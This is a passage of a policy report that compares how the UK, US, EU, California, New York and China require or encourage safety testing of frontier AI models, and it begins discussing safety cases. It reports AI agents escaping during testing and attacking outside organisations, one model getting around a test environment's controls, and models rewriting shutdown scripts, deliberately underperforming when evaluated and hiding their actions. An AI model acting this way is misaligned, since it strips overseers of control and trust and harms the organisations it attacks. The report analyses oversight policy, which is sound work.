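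The White House relented, and the institute got its access back after 17 days. But the models had already gone on sale, so British testers who had to wait could no longer test them before release. Nobody had broken a rule. The arrangement works only while the developer and its home government both want it to, so it is a weak match for a request with the words "should mandate".

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute offers to help companies develop good practice that could later become formal standards, and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. It would have good reason to be tactful, since it needs the companies' cooperation every few weeks. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

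### The American center and the June order

The US government has two routes for testing models, one through the Commerce Department and a newer one through the security agencies.

The Commerce Department's testing center began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In August 2024, a month before the Venice statement, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. That November it published the results of a joint test with the British institute on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards.

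ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months. According to two former officials, the White House recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that this could let politics affect the results, while others think it could bring the center more influence and money.

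The center is independent of the developers, as the Venice signatories wanted. They also wanted audits to provide transparency, but a test provides very little transparency if nobody outside government can read it.

The security agencies' route comes from the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the full procedure, which has four steps:

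1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models, and a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model, including one still under development, is over the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, and a model over the line becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
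4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The public release comes after all these steps, so the 30 days fall earlier than "30 days before launch" would suggest, which gives defenders more time. But each step that involves a developer depends on its consent. The NSA director must consult several officials before deciding whether the order covers a model. The director does not have to consult the Commerce Department, whose center has been testing models since 2024, though the department has a consulting role in designing the process.

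An earlier draft gave the government a longer review window of 90 days, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", raised concerns.

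The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the measurements or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There are decent reasons to classify a hacking benchmark, since developers could train their models on the questions and attackers could learn from them, but it is harder to see why the scheme's rules should be secret too.

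The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges who is over it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from developers. This would bring the American scheme closer to the Venice request for independent third parties, though it would add some time.

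"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how extensive a system it sets up for reviewing models before release. The September episode also suggests such pressure, because the official described it as standing policy that American review comes first. A company that sells to the government and needs its goodwill on many other matters might find such a request hard to refuse. But this pressure is unreliable because it lasts only as long as the White House chooses to apply it.

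### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (the Act's term for red teaming), and to assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

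The article does not say when the tests must happen. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, says that developers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties. Still, a developer that tested only after launch would struggle to explain how it had assessed the risks of launching.

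The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show that it does some other way.

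The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control can include self-replication, power seeking and deception of overseers, so the four risks cover most of what the Beijing signatories had in mind. Developers must also define tiers of risk, mostly in terms of capabilities, and say in advance what they will do when a model reaches each one. This closely resembles the early-warning thresholds from Venice, except that each company sets its own tiers.

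Signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators as well as doing their own tests, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or the developer looked for qualified evaluators early on and could not find any. The second exception is understandable in a young field with few qualified testers, but it also gives developers an excuse not to look very hard. The outside evaluators only test the model, whereas the auditors proposed in the Venice statement would also question staff and go through records.

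A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria. It must normally send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the day of release. The office does not have to approve the report, so the developer decides whether to release the model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules after a model's release. It can demand information, evaluate the model itself or through experts, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recalling an open-weight model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

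In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the agents that escaped over the summer. Euronews called this the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had opened none by 6 December. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

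### California and New York

No federal law requires an American developer to test a frontier model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

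By the time it releases a new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. It may lawfully report that none did. The state does not test the model or approve the release, but it can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its own published rules.

So the law makes a company's voluntary commitments binding, but lets the company decide what to commit to. A developer that commits to thorough tests before every release must carry them out. A developer could limit its obligations by writing a vaguer framework, though customers, journalists and competitors would be able to read it.

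New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have been the closest American match to the Venice and Oxford requests, because a bad enough test result would have made a release illegal. The governor and legislature then agreed on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law now mostly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

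### London's legal compact

The London signatories didn't define the "legal compact" that was to contain the cyber thresholds. The official Chinese translation, which Tsinghua AIR published, uses 契约, a common word for a contract. That suggests an agreement that developers would sign and courts could enforce, though it could also mean a treaty between states.

The American order, signed six weeks later, has several of the same parts: a cyber threshold, a test before release and a short delay. Its use of trusted partners also resembles another London proposal, that developers give "validated defenders" early access so that they can fix weaknesses before wider release. Anthropic had already done much the same with Mythos in April, so the signatories may well have been recommending what they had just seen it do. The order lacks what the signatories thought most important, because the NSA director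 sets the threshold without needing the developers' agreement and no developer has a legal duty to submit a model.

In September, after the reports of escaped agents, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News notes that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. The written pact is very different from the London proposal.

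The EU's Code of Practice is closer to the London proposal. Developers and outside experts helped shape it, signing is voluntary, and the law behind it carries fines. But the Code lets developers set their own thresholds, while the London proposal would give governments a say in them. A system that did what the London signatories asked for would combine the American threshold with European enforcement.

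Even a proper compact would give defenders only limited time if it covered only companies that keep their models on their own servers. The UK institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the American agencies use their full 30 days on a closed model, defenders get a head start, but criminals can probably download something similar within a year. The signatories singled out open-weight models and said that the United States and China had a special responsibility to coordinate.

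### Harm before release

OpenAI was still testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. A rule requiring companies to test models before release would not have prevented these attacks, because they happened during testing.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers began to dispute the Act's reach as soon as the AI Office started asking questions. If the exemption covers everything that happens inside a laboratory, the Commission can't punish a developer whose agent escapes from one.

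Stanciuc, citing people familiar with the Commission's possible case, reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code of Practice supports this argument because its signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The exemption also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory. An agent that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world, but its escape is not a planned trial, so a court might not apply the exception.

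If the developer later sold the model, the Commission can argue that the risk assessment for that release should have covered what happened in testing. If the model was experimental and never reached the market, it is hard to see which duty the developer broke. The Act might therefore apply least to the most dangerous models, since a company may keep a model to itself because it is too dangerous to sell.

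Internal use creates a similar gap. A company can use a model for months to write code or run experiments before any customer sees it. According to another recital in the AI Act, the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. California's law is clearer, requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to send the state summaries, by default every three months. The summaries only disclose the developers' assessments, but they cover a period that most pre-release tests miss.

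The UK institute now says that risks are emerging earlier, during development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from September 2026, similarly objects that evaluators have mostly tested models from outside the company and shortly before deployment, although much of the risk depends on how the developer uses and controls its models internally. It proposes giving independent evaluators access much like an employee's, with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether the models are trustworthy.

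The heads of frontier companies committed to hosting such evaluators the same month. The access they promised is close to the "staff, systems and records" of the Venice statement, and closer than anything in the British or American government schemes, but no law requires it. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

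The signatories had partly foreseen that systems could cause harm before release. At Oxford they wanted developers of the most advanced systems to prove safety during training, and in Venice they wrote of systems that companies "develop or deploy". The London cyber proposal ties tests to release, so a developer could have followed it fully and still had the Hugging Face break-in.

Testing earlier doesn't solve everything either, because the test itself can be dangerous. The UK institute, a government body with no product to sell, also lost control of agents during a test. If a model is capable enough to be worth testing for hacking, the test needs the sort of containment biologists use for dangerous viruses. The EU and American rules on testing contain little about how to run a test safely, and neither the Venice nor the London signatories asked for rules on this.

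### Amodei's plan and the objection to it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation that would go further than any of these regimes. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, though Amodei does not want a general pause.

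The plan would close some of the gaps left by pre-release testing. The power to block training applies before a model is finished, and the waiting period covers internal use, when a model could speed up AI research without ever going on sale. The power to block training is also firmer than the Venice proposal, which let states decide whether to require experts' approval before further training.

David Sacks, now an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable in principle, because Anthropic can pay for evaluators and lawyers, and wait three months, more easily than a start-up can. Its staff also know more about testing than most officials do, so the company would probably have a large say in what counts as a good test. In September,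 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Their support could mean that the danger is obvious to everyone close to it, or that the leading companies share a commercial interest.

But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a large risk for a company to take if it only wants an advantage. A law can spare small developers, as California's does by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. The objection also applies to the alternative, the June order, under which companies and security agencies settle the details in private and choose trusted partners together, with no published criteria. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a developer had captured that process. Publishing the tests and letting independent bodies run them would reduce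 the risk of capture under either system.

### How the regimes score

The table applies the five questions from the start of the report to each regime as it stood in early December 2026. It leaves out Amodei's plan, which is only a proposal.

| Regime | Is testing compulsory? | Before release? | Independent of the developer? | Red-line risks covered | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
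| UK AI Security Institute | No | Usually | Yes | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | No |
| US center (CAISSI) | No | Yes, where a developer has agreed | Yes, though its staff may now report informally to the White House | Biology and cyberattacks in its 2024 joint test; it no longer publishes results | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Yes, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Yes, but one agency sets and applies the threshold | Cyberattacks only | No |
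| EU AI Act | Yes | Expected, though only a recital says so | Partly: the developer tests, and the Commission can run its own evaluation | "Systemic risks", defined broadly | Partly: the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, most likely after release |
| EU Code of Practice | For companies that sign | Yes | Partly: outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Nearly all | Partly: the developer must hold back a model that fails its own criteria |
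| California's SB 53 | Only what the developer's own framework promises | Results are due by release | No, but the developer must disclose any outside role | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Only if the developer's framework says so |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | No | Much as in California | No, after the amendments removed the ban |

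## Testing before release in China

Since August 2023, two months before the first IDAIS meeting, China has required companies to test public generative AI services before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and several ministries set this requirement in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Unlike the British and American schemes, it is compulsory, and the regulator can keep a service off the market. But the tests mostly concern what a chatbot says, such as how it handles political questions or personal information, and they barely cover the Beijing red lines.

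### From training data to filing

Article 17 of the measures calls for a security assessment of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which is broad enough to include a general-purpose chatbot. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the criteria for that assessment came from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document of February 2024 known as TC260-003. TC260 is the committee under the CAC that writes many of China's AI standards. A national standard, GB/T 45654, followed on 1 November 2025. Its text is in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC).

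Under these two documents, a developer with a new chatbot goes through five stages:

1. Before collecting training data from a source, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy" information, the source is off limits. The developer samples again after collection, with the same limit, and then filters all the data.
2. During training, the developer treats the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. The standard suggests keeping a bank of risky test questions and retesting after each update.
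3. The developer tests the model's answers and refusals against fixed pass marks.
4. The developer writes an assessment report and submits it to the regulator as part of a filing (备案).
5. After launch, the developer keeps monitoring the service and retrains the model to fix the problems it finds.

A filing works much like a licence because the CAC can withhold it. TC260 wrote its requirements partly to help officials judge how safe a service is. TC260-003 also required companies building on someone else's model to use one that already had a filing, so a developer without a filing would lose business customers as well as public users.

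The table gives the main pass marks. The sample sizes come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor that advises on compliance. It also says that people must check 4,000 items of training data by hand.

| What the developer tests | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by automated scan | 10% of the data | More than 98% acceptable |
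| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |

Under the national standard, a model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others, so a developer cannot pass by making a model that refuses everything.

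### What the pass marks measure

The 31 risks fall into five categories, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated both documents, says some are familiar everywhere, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Others, such as how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history, are specific to the censored Chinese internet.

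The 90% pass mark applies to the average across all these risks. Suppose a developer spreads the 1,000 questions evenly, with about 32 for each risk. A model could fail every question on three of the risks, 96 questions in all, and still pass with 90.4%.

The refusal test is stricter, but 95% is a low threshold for the most dangerous requests. A model that refuses a dangerous question 95% of the time has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of answering it at least once in ten independent tries. A single insult matters little, but a single answer that supplies a missing step in making a nerve agent may be enough to cause serious harm.

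The tests also measure a model's answers, whereas most of the Beijing red lines concern its abilities. A model that is very good at hacking could pass easily, because a question bank does not give it a network to break into. For the same reason, the tests would not show whether a model could copy itself, gather power or mislead its testers. A request for help with a weapon might well count as an extreme question, but a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked on that occasion, not how much the model knows. The closest thing to a red-line test is probably the requirement that developers regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input.

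TC260 once included severe risks in these requirements. In the general provisions of TC260-003, it told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. Of the five Beijing red lines, this covers much of four and leaves out power seeking. The document is dated 29 February 2024, ten days before the Beijing meeting opened, so the clause cannot have come from the Beijing statement.

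The clause called for attention and caution, which nobody can score. The national standard has no chapter of general provisions, and its introduction and scope do not mention these risks. The change is a little surprising because one of the standard's drafters, Pan Xudong, led the Fudan experiments on self-replication.

The regime also covers only services offered to the public, so a developer can train a model, test it and use it internally for months without filing anything. Open-weight models probably fall outside it too, because the standards define a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface, and a downloadable file of weights is not such an interface. On a plain reading, a company could publish the weights first and file later, when it opened a chatbot based on them.

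### Severe risks in the safety framework

TC260 has dealt with severe risks mainly in a different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, and has published a new edition of it every September since 2024. The first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), came out on 9 September 2024, the day after the Venice meeting ended and six months after the Beijing meeting.

According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, TC260 could not rule out in that edition that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The Beijing red lines cover replication and power seeking but not self-awareness, which would be much harder to test for.

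The second edition, in September 2025, added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence could come first. It also introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who helped draft TC260-003, wrote that this edition brought existential risks into policy considerations.

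TC260 released the third edition of its framework on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, as reported in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The earlier loss-of-control scenarios were about the future, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also describes things models have already done. According to the industry reports it draws on, some models refused to stop when a user shut down the service, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. Others noticed they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Models also escaped isolation to improve their test scores and broke into real outside systems, which sounds very much like the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier.

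TC260 now lists deceiving evaluators and hiding real abilities among the risks that come from models themselves. In a section on cybersecurity, it warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task could form the intention to attack a system and carry out the attack by itself. It also says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and that people should watch whether this goes beyond what humans can foresee and control.

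Some of the new wording has strong political backing. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI, quotes a speech Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". The framework's principle on loss of control lists the same measures and ends with almost the same words.

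The table sets the Beijing red lines beside the closest wording in the three editions.

| Beijing red line | Closest wording from TC260 | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Future AI might replicate itself; AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement | 1.0 and 2.0; 3.0 |
| Power seeking | AI might seek power; models may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation | 1.0 and 2.0; 3.0 |
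| Assisting weapon development | Extremists and terrorists may acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | 2.0 |
| Cyberattacks | An agent may form the intention to attack and complete the attack on its own | 3.0 |
| Deception | A model may actively deceive evaluators and hide its real abilities | 3.0 |

TC260 has therefore described all five dangers, but as risks to reduce, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted to rule them out. On loss of control, the signatories set their limit early, at the ability to replicate. In TC260's first two editions, replication was one step in a scenario that ended with AI competing against people for control, and a regulator could not easily tell at which step to intervene.

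The difference on weapons is more practical. The Beijing red line concerns how much a model helps people with weapons, which requires testing the finished model. In the second edition, TC260 treated the problem as the spread of dangerous knowledge, and one of its remedies was keeping sensitive material on weapons and missiles out of the training data. Removing such material probably helps, and an inspector can check whether developers have done it. But a model that has learned a lot of ordinary chemistry may be able to work out some of what its developer removed, and only a test of the finished model would show that.

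TC260 also grades risks, but it considers how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, whereas the Venice thresholds depend on measured capability alone. TC260 might therefore give a very capable model with a few hundred users a lower grade than a weaker one with millions, even if only the more capable model could help someone build a weapon.

### Which texts bind developers

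The framework is not binding. In an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls the third edition a benchmark that regulators may follow. The national standard is formally only recommended, as the "T" in GB/T indicates, but the filing process relies on it, so a developer who wants a filing has to meet it. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's more demanding parts, because competition among Chinese developers is fierce and new models come out quickly.

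| Text | Does it bind? | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, August 2023 | Yes, for public services | None singled out for testing; the assessment is mostly about content |
| GB/T 45654, November 2025 | Formally no, in practice yes for a filing | Checks for backdoors; no tests of red-line abilities among its main pass marks |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Official guidelines, weaker than a law | Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents |
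| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | No | Describes loss of control, deception and autonomous cyberattacks |
| AI legislation and life-cycle standards, announced November 2026 | Not yet | Depends on the drafts |

The announcement in the last row could change what the other rows describe. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). A foreign ministry official had told a UN meeting in August that research on a broader AI law was speeding up. Standards for the whole life cycle could apply during development and internal use, which the filing regime does not cover and where several of the 2026 incidents happened. For now, the announcement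 imposes no duties.

China may act on it fairly quickly. TC260 took only four months after the first framework to draft a plan for the technical standards that would implement it. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a CAC technical centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. These checks are fairly basic, and most are easier than measuring whether a model could escape. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework's third edition, described an assessment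 system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

The clearest Chinese-led call for the kind of testing the IDAIS signatories wanted came in November 2026 from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Its report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), says that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, "dangerous capability evaluations and red teaming should take place before deployment". It calls for developers to set capability thresholds in advance and to postpone a release if necessary. The report cites the Beijing and London statements. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the developer MiniMax, but it does not represent their employers' positions, and no regulator has to act on it.

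### The voluntary commitments

Companies have also made AI safety commitments through CAICT, the state institute whose staff signed in Shanghai, and its partner, an AI industry alliance. Seventeen companies signed the commitments in December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025, when CAICT and the alliance released an updated version. The new signatories were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, which sell cybersecurity products, so the growth came mostly from outside frontier model development.

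There are now seven commitments. Under the first five, companies agree to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure and be transparent about their models. The sixth is to advance research on frontier safety, and it now also includes preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing more carefully how people could abuse AI in high-risk situations. The seventh is to take part in international discussions on safety.

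The sixth commitment is the closest to the red lines, but Concordia AI points out that the commitment does not define the frontier risks it refers to. The update also removed references to AI agents and to embodied AI, such as robots. With hindsight, dropping agents was a mistake, since they caused most of the trouble a year later.

CAICT has also collected 43 common practices that companies use to carry out the commitments, and published short summaries of them. Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail about what any one company does. The summaries show what sort of measures the signatories favour, but not which models a company tested for weapons knowledge or hacking, what the results were, or whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

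CAICT wrote in its January 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that safety testing was becoming harder and that the industry's defences were still at an exploratory stage.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, does not test models itself. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it advises the government as well as representing China abroad. It launched alongside the Paris AI summit, and its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua University.

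The members are universities such as Tsinghua, government-backed research centres such as the Beijing Academy of AI, and research groups under the industry ministry, including CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last of these has little background in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to coordinate, or to speak for industrial development among many people worried about risk. Spreading the role across several institutions also lets the government avoid choosing one as the national authority on frontier AI.

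The association's ties to the state were unclear at first. Its leaders said they had the government's support, and in July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, became the first official to confirm it publicly. He said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", according to Concordia AI. Government support does not amount to legal authority, and the association has shown few signs of taking on regulatory work in China.

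Testing is left to its members. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI all evaluate models. Their tests range from looking for answers that harm China's national image to checking whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the nature and quality of this work are sometimes unclear. The Shanghai laboratory's published reports are an exception because they describe the experiments in enough detail for outsiders to criticize them.

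### What the signatories' companies publish

Staff from three Chinese developers, Zhipu, ByteDance and Stepfun, have signed IDAIS statements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a policy on how they will handle severe risks as their models improve. The list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company.

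The list is not recent, and Zhipu has since helped Concordia AI write the 2026 open-weight risk framework. That framework only describes a method, so to judge whether Zhipu follows it, an outsider would need the results and date of each test on a particular model.

GLM-5.2 is the open-weight Zhipu model whose hacking skills the UK institute measured. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face used it to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the job. The model was clearly capable enough to help with a serious cyber investigation, and skills that help trace an attack can also help someone plan one. But this evidence came from outsiders after the weights were public. The Venice signatories wanted developers to give the authorities such evidence before release, when the model could still be held back.

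The filing system gives the public little information about test results. TC260-003 requires a chatbot's provider to tell users about the service's limitations, the models and algorithms behind it, and the personal information it collects. It does not require the provider to tell them the test results. The regulator receives an assessment report, but customers and foreign governments do not routinely see it.

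More worryingly, in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot, got around the controls of a British institute's test environment. Passing a content test would not have ruled out that behaviour, because such a test does not put the model in an environment it could try to leave.

### Whether the Chinese system is stricter

On paper, China has the strongest system described so far. Testing is compulsory before launch, the pass marks are numerical, and the regulator can refuse approval. European law requires tests but lets the developer decide whether to release, and British and American government tests are voluntary. Someone who cares mainly about whether the state can block a release would reasonably call China stricter.

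Sheehan and Singer argue that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. In their view, China's evaluation of frontier risks lags behind that of the United States, and Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk. Singer and colleagues similarly found that China's participation in the international talks had not yet led to rigorous safety evaluations of its frontier models at home. Both judgements date from 2025, before the third framework and the announcement on legislation, but neither of those has yet added a compulsory test for a red-line ability.

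The two views are compatible, and the second matters more for the red lines. A regulator that can block a release gives little protection against dangerous abilities it does not test for. The content tests may also draw effort away from severe risks, since a developer with limited staff will work first on whatever could cause its filing to be rejected.

The value of the existing system depends on whether China can add other tests to it. The legal duty, the reports and the officials who read them are already in place, so the CAC could in principle require a dangerous-capability test by adding another annex to the standard. Carrying out the test would be much harder. Assessors can score 1,000 chatbot answers with ordinary staff and software, but they would need biologists to measure how much a model helps with a pathogen. They would also need a secure environment and a version of the model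 without its safeguards to measure its hacking ability. The CAC would also have to extend the duty to open weights and internal use, or developers could release or use the most dangerous models without putting them through the new test.

If the planned standards did both, China would come closer than any Western government does now to meeting the Venice request that states "should mandate" testing for dangerous capabilities. CnAISDA's member institutions already have some of the expertise, and the Shanghai laboratory has published tests that regulators could start from. The government would still have to accept that a Chinese model might fail the tests and reach the market late, while it is pressing companies to spread AI through the whole economy.

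## Safety cases and outside audits of developers

The IDAIS signatories wanted AI developers to bear the burden of proving that their models are safe, as a nuclear operator must do before switching on a plant. Regulators would not have to prove that a model is dangerous. This matters most when the evidence is unclear. If nobody can tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, the developer can normally sell it, but under the signatories' rule it would stay in the laboratory.

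In Beijing, IDAIS gave rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as examples of how a developer might make its case, so good test results alone might have been enough. Six months later, the Venice signatories called testing "insufficient to provide safety guarantees" for advanced systems. They wanted a high-confidence safety case, which IDAIS defined as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe. For the most advanced systems, the case should also cover the developer's own organisation, including staff incentives and who is accountable for what.

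Noema magazine's version of the Venice text, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, uses slightly different wording and requires the developer to show "a low probability of harm". A probability is easier to check than the word "safe", but neither version gives a figure.

The Shanghai signatories again asked for safety assurance and monitoring, and also asked for research on AI that is safe by design. Engineers would build such a system so that certain failures could not happen, so the developer would have less to establish by testing.

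### What a safety case contains

In the usual procedure, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. An independent third party reviews it, and it then goes to the people who make the decision, perhaps a board or a regulator. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define the goal as showing that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context". A case for a customer-service chatbot would therefore not cover the same model working as an agent on the developer's own code.

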